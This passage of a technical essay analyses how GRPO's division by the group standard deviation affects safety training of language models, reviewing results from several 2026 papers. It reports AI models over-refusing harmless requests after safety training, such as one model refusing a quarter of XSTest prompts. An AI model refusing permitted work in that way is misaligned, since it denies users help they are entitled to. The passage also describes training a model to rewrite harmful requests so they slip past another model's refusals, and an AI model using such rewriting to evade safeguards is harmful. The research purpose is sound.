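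The effect is less stark when the forecasts cover a wider range. Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation for large groups in which the division weights the two outcomes by 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, where σ₁ is the typical spread of rewards when the event happens and σ₀ is the typical spread when it doesn't. If the forecasts cover the whole range evenly, the two spreads are about equal and the division does little harm. Once most forecasts are above one half, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, and the division shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong. The forecasts then rise further, which widens the gap between the spreads. They find the same distortion in calculations with squared error, another common scoring rule.

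An ordinary 0-or-1 safety reward doesn't have this problem, because a judge scores each completion on its own contents. The problem could arise if a trainer simulated the consequences of answering an ambiguous request. Suppose the user behind a request is harmless 90% of the time and malicious 10% of the time, and the trainer draws one user for each group. Answering scores 1 with the harmless user and −20 with the malicious one, and refusing scores 0. Answering averages −1.1, so the model should refuse. But after the division, the advantage of answering is the same size for both users, positive for the harmless one and negative for the malicious one. The positive advantage occurs nine times as often, so training would favour answering however severe the harm. Scoring each completion by its average result over both users would avoid this.

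### What GRPO did to four reasoning models

Most safety runs on language models have kept the division and changed other things. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to four reasoning models as a baseline for their method, Beacon. They measured how often each model gave a harmful response to three sets of harmful requests, using one completion per request. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The harmful-response rates below are averages over the three sets, calculated from their results.

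| Model | Harmful responses, before → after GRPO | Over-refusal, before → after | Reasoning accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% → 33.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% → 20.0% | 0.4% → 2.0% | 76.1% → 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% → 30.8% | 1.2% → 6.4% | 69.2% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% → 13.0% | 0.4% → 25.6% | 67.7% → 63.3% |

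GRPO helped the two DeepSeek models far more than the two Qwen models, but the model with the largest fall in harmful responses also came to refuse a quarter of the harmless requests and lost more than four points of reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-4B's average harmful-response rate rose slightly because its rate on StrongREJECT jumped from 8.3% to 32.0%, while its rates on the other two sets fell. There is no obvious explanation for the jump, and Qwen3-8B's rate on StrongREJECT fell.

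The table includes no matching runs without the division, so it can't show whether σ contributed to these results. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the lack of variation within groups. When they trained on harmful prompts with a 0-or-1 safety reward, half of the groups of eight consisted entirely of unsafe completions and so produced no update. If every prompt were equally hard, that share would imply an unsafe rate of about 92%. Another 36% of groups would then contain a single refusal, and almost none would contain a single unsafe completion. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so some groups must have had a single unsafe completion among seven refusals. Still, much of this training took place where the division enlarges the reward for a rare refusal, which is far from the conditions for a model that nearly always refuses.

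Unsafe completions also became more varied in meaning during training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, an optional term that rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs. In a unanimous group, only this term and the KL penalty act. They prove that if all the responses within reach are unsafe and equally rewarded, the best policy under these two terms makes each response's probability proportional to

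π_ref^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H).

Here π_ref is the response's probability under the reference model, and λ_KL and λ_H are the strengths of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The runs set both strengths to 1, so α is one half. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% would then move to 75% and 25%, making the model less predictable but no safer.

This effect would not appear in a run without an entropy bonus, and dividing by σ limits the bonus's influence. With 0-or-1 rewards, the division at least doubles every advantage in a mixed group but leaves the entropy bonus and the KL penalty unchanged. Turning off the division would therefore at least double the influence of both terms relative to the safety reward, unless the trainer also reduced their strengths.

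### Keeping only the sharpest contrasts

Beacon includes a filter that ranks the eight completions in each group by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps and drops the fourth. Chen and colleagues reason that completions with advantages near zero add little and dilute the rest.

Assuming 0-or-1 rewards, the filter drops two refusals from a group with seven refusals and one unsafe completion. Because it does so after GRPO has calculated the advantages, the remaining advantages no longer add up to zero. The unsafe completion keeps its −2.65, while the five remaining refusals total +1.89. In a group with one refusal and seven unsafe completions, the refusal keeps its +2.65, while the five remaining unsafe completions total −1.89. The filter thus adds to the emphasis on whichever outcome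 is rare. Dividing by σ never changes the ranking, so it doesn't affect which pairs the filter keeps, but it triples the imbalance in these two cases, from 0.25 to 0.76.

Chen and colleagues combine the filter with three other changes. They train the model to imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt, which provides a training signal even when every sampled completion is unsafe. They reward answers to harmless prompts for usefulness and honesty as well as safety, and they apply an extra KL penalty on those prompts. They measure safety error as the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate. With all four changes, Qwen3-8B's safety error was 1.9%, compared with 15.5% under GRPO. When human annotators judged the outputs, the figures were 1.9% and 16.8%.

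Removing only the filter raised the error from 1.9% to 5.4%. Keeping three quarters of the completions worked better than keeping all of them, while keeping a quarter generally made things worse. This suggests that some extra emphasis on sharp contrasts helps, but the evidence is shaky. The filter alone reportedly cut GRPO's error from 15.5% to 5.2%, which is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that discards two of every eight completions. The same results also list an average error of 2.4% with an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, which can't be the same four-part average because over-refusal alone would contribute 3.6 points.

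Chen and colleagues came closest to comparing normalizations when they ran a set of alternative methods on Qwen3-8B. None beat ordinary GRPO's safety error of 15.5%. GDPO had an error of 16.1%, and NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, which address vanishing advantages in other settings, had errors of 16.1% and 16.5%. However, GDPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, and with a single reward it differs from GRPO only in the extra normalization over the batch, so one would expect the two to score similarly.

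### Supplying the refusals that the model doesn't sample

Lee and colleagues address the shortage of refusals without reinforcement learning. In their method, THINKSAFE, they tell the model that each harmful prompt is harmful and instruct it to refuse. They discard the responses that a safety classifier flags, then fine-tune the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. They compared THINKSAFE with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. Safety error is again the average of three harmful-response rates and over-refusal.

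| Training | Safety error | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| THINKSAFE | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| THINKSAFE with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

In the last method, the model samples its own completions, as in GRPO, but a copy of the model that sees the refusal instruction supplies a target for every token. This provides a training signal even when every completion to a prompt is unsafe. The method's success is consistent with Chen and colleagues' diagnosis that GRPO mainly lacked safe examples to learn from, which a different divisor would not have supplied.

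Another test gives indirect evidence about prompts that a model already handles well. Lee and colleagues left out the refusal instruction, sampled five responses to each prompt, and kept a prompt only if the classifier passed all five. This strongly favours prompts that are already safe, since a prompt with a 95% safe rate is kept 77% of the time and one with a 50% safe rate only 3% of the time. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the resulting data raised its safety error slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas THINKSAFE reached 4.5%. More training on nearly safe prompts did not reduce the average error, but this method trains the model only on more refusals, while GRPO's extra weight on such prompts also acts on the occasional unsafe answer.

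### A vanishing signal that doesn't vanish

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, make a stronger claim about normalization. They train one model to rewrite harmful requests so that they slip past a second model's refusals, and then train the second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse the rewrites. The second model's reward is 0 for complying and

0.55 + 0.45 × Q

for refusing, where Q is a quality score between 0 and 1. A judge gives a higher Q to refusals that explain themselves and point the user to something constructive.

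About half of the training prompts were plain harmful requests, which the model already refused. The rest were rewritten requests that it complied with. According to Markasserithodi and colleagues, most completions score between 0.55 and 1 on the plain requests and 0 on the rewritten ones, and normalization leaves a "near-zero gradient signal" in both cases.

This is right for the rewrites if all the completions in a group comply, because identical rewards give advantages of zero. It is wrong about the advantages for the plain requests. After division by the population standard deviation, the squared advantages in any group with unequal scores average 1, ignoring the small constant δ, so at least one advantage must be 1 or more in size. For example, eight refusals with scores spread evenly from 0.55 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.147 and get advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Without the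 division, the range would shrink to −0.23 to +0.23.

However, no completion in such a group complies, so the signal concerns the quality of refusals. If the refusals are nearly identical in wording, their gradients largely cancel and the update may be small. The small update would then be due to the similarity of the completions rather than the normalization.

If one of the eight complies instead, and the other seven still range evenly from 0.55 to 1, the compliant answer gets an advantage of −2.32, the weakest refusal −0.44 and the best refusal +1.10. The floor of 0.55 guarantees that every refusal ranks above every compliant answer, but training still discourages the weaker refusals because they score below the group's mean.

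Markasserithodi and colleagues left harmless prompts out of this stage for a similar reason. They write that the model already earned a reward of about 0.8 on them, so the training signal would be near zero. But a high average reward doesn't imply a weak signal, because advantages depend on differences in reward between completions. The researchers later added harmless prompts during supervised fine-tuning. The final model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it refused more XSTest requests than before, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Because both stages contributed to the final model, these figures don't show whether leaving the prompts out of the first stage did harm.

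After the first stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0%, so GRPO clearly had some signal to learn from. The starting figure is low partly because the rewrites were chosen for the training set after the model had complied with them, and it might have refused some on another attempt. That would also explain why there were refusals for GRPO to reinforce. When seven completions comply and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 with the division, whatever its quality score, compared with +0.48 to +0.875 without the division, depending on its quality.

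### The comparison that is missing

Kumar and colleagues warn in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that unsafe prompts would dominate training without normalization. Their warning concerns image models and rewards whose scale differs from prompt to prompt. It applies much less to 0-or-1 rewards, because even without dividing by the standard deviation, a group split evenly between safe and unsafe completions usually counts for more than a group with a single unsafe completion.

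Scaling the rewards in advance, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did in their runs without the division, also removes much of the danger. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, which used the division, their runs show that safety training can work either way. The two sets of runs differ in models, prompts, rewards and judges, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of dividing by σ.

None of these language-model safety runs changes only the division, and there appears to be no published run that does so and reports the unsafe rate, over-refusal and stability. The usual tests would also be too small to detect a difference in rare unsafe completions. Distinguishing an unsafe rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 independent completions from each model, for a standard test at the 5% level with 80% power. Completions to the same prompt are not fully independent, so a test that samples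 several per prompt would need more. A comparison of the two versions on a few hundred requests, with one completion each, could easily show no difference even if one version had halved the unsafe rate.
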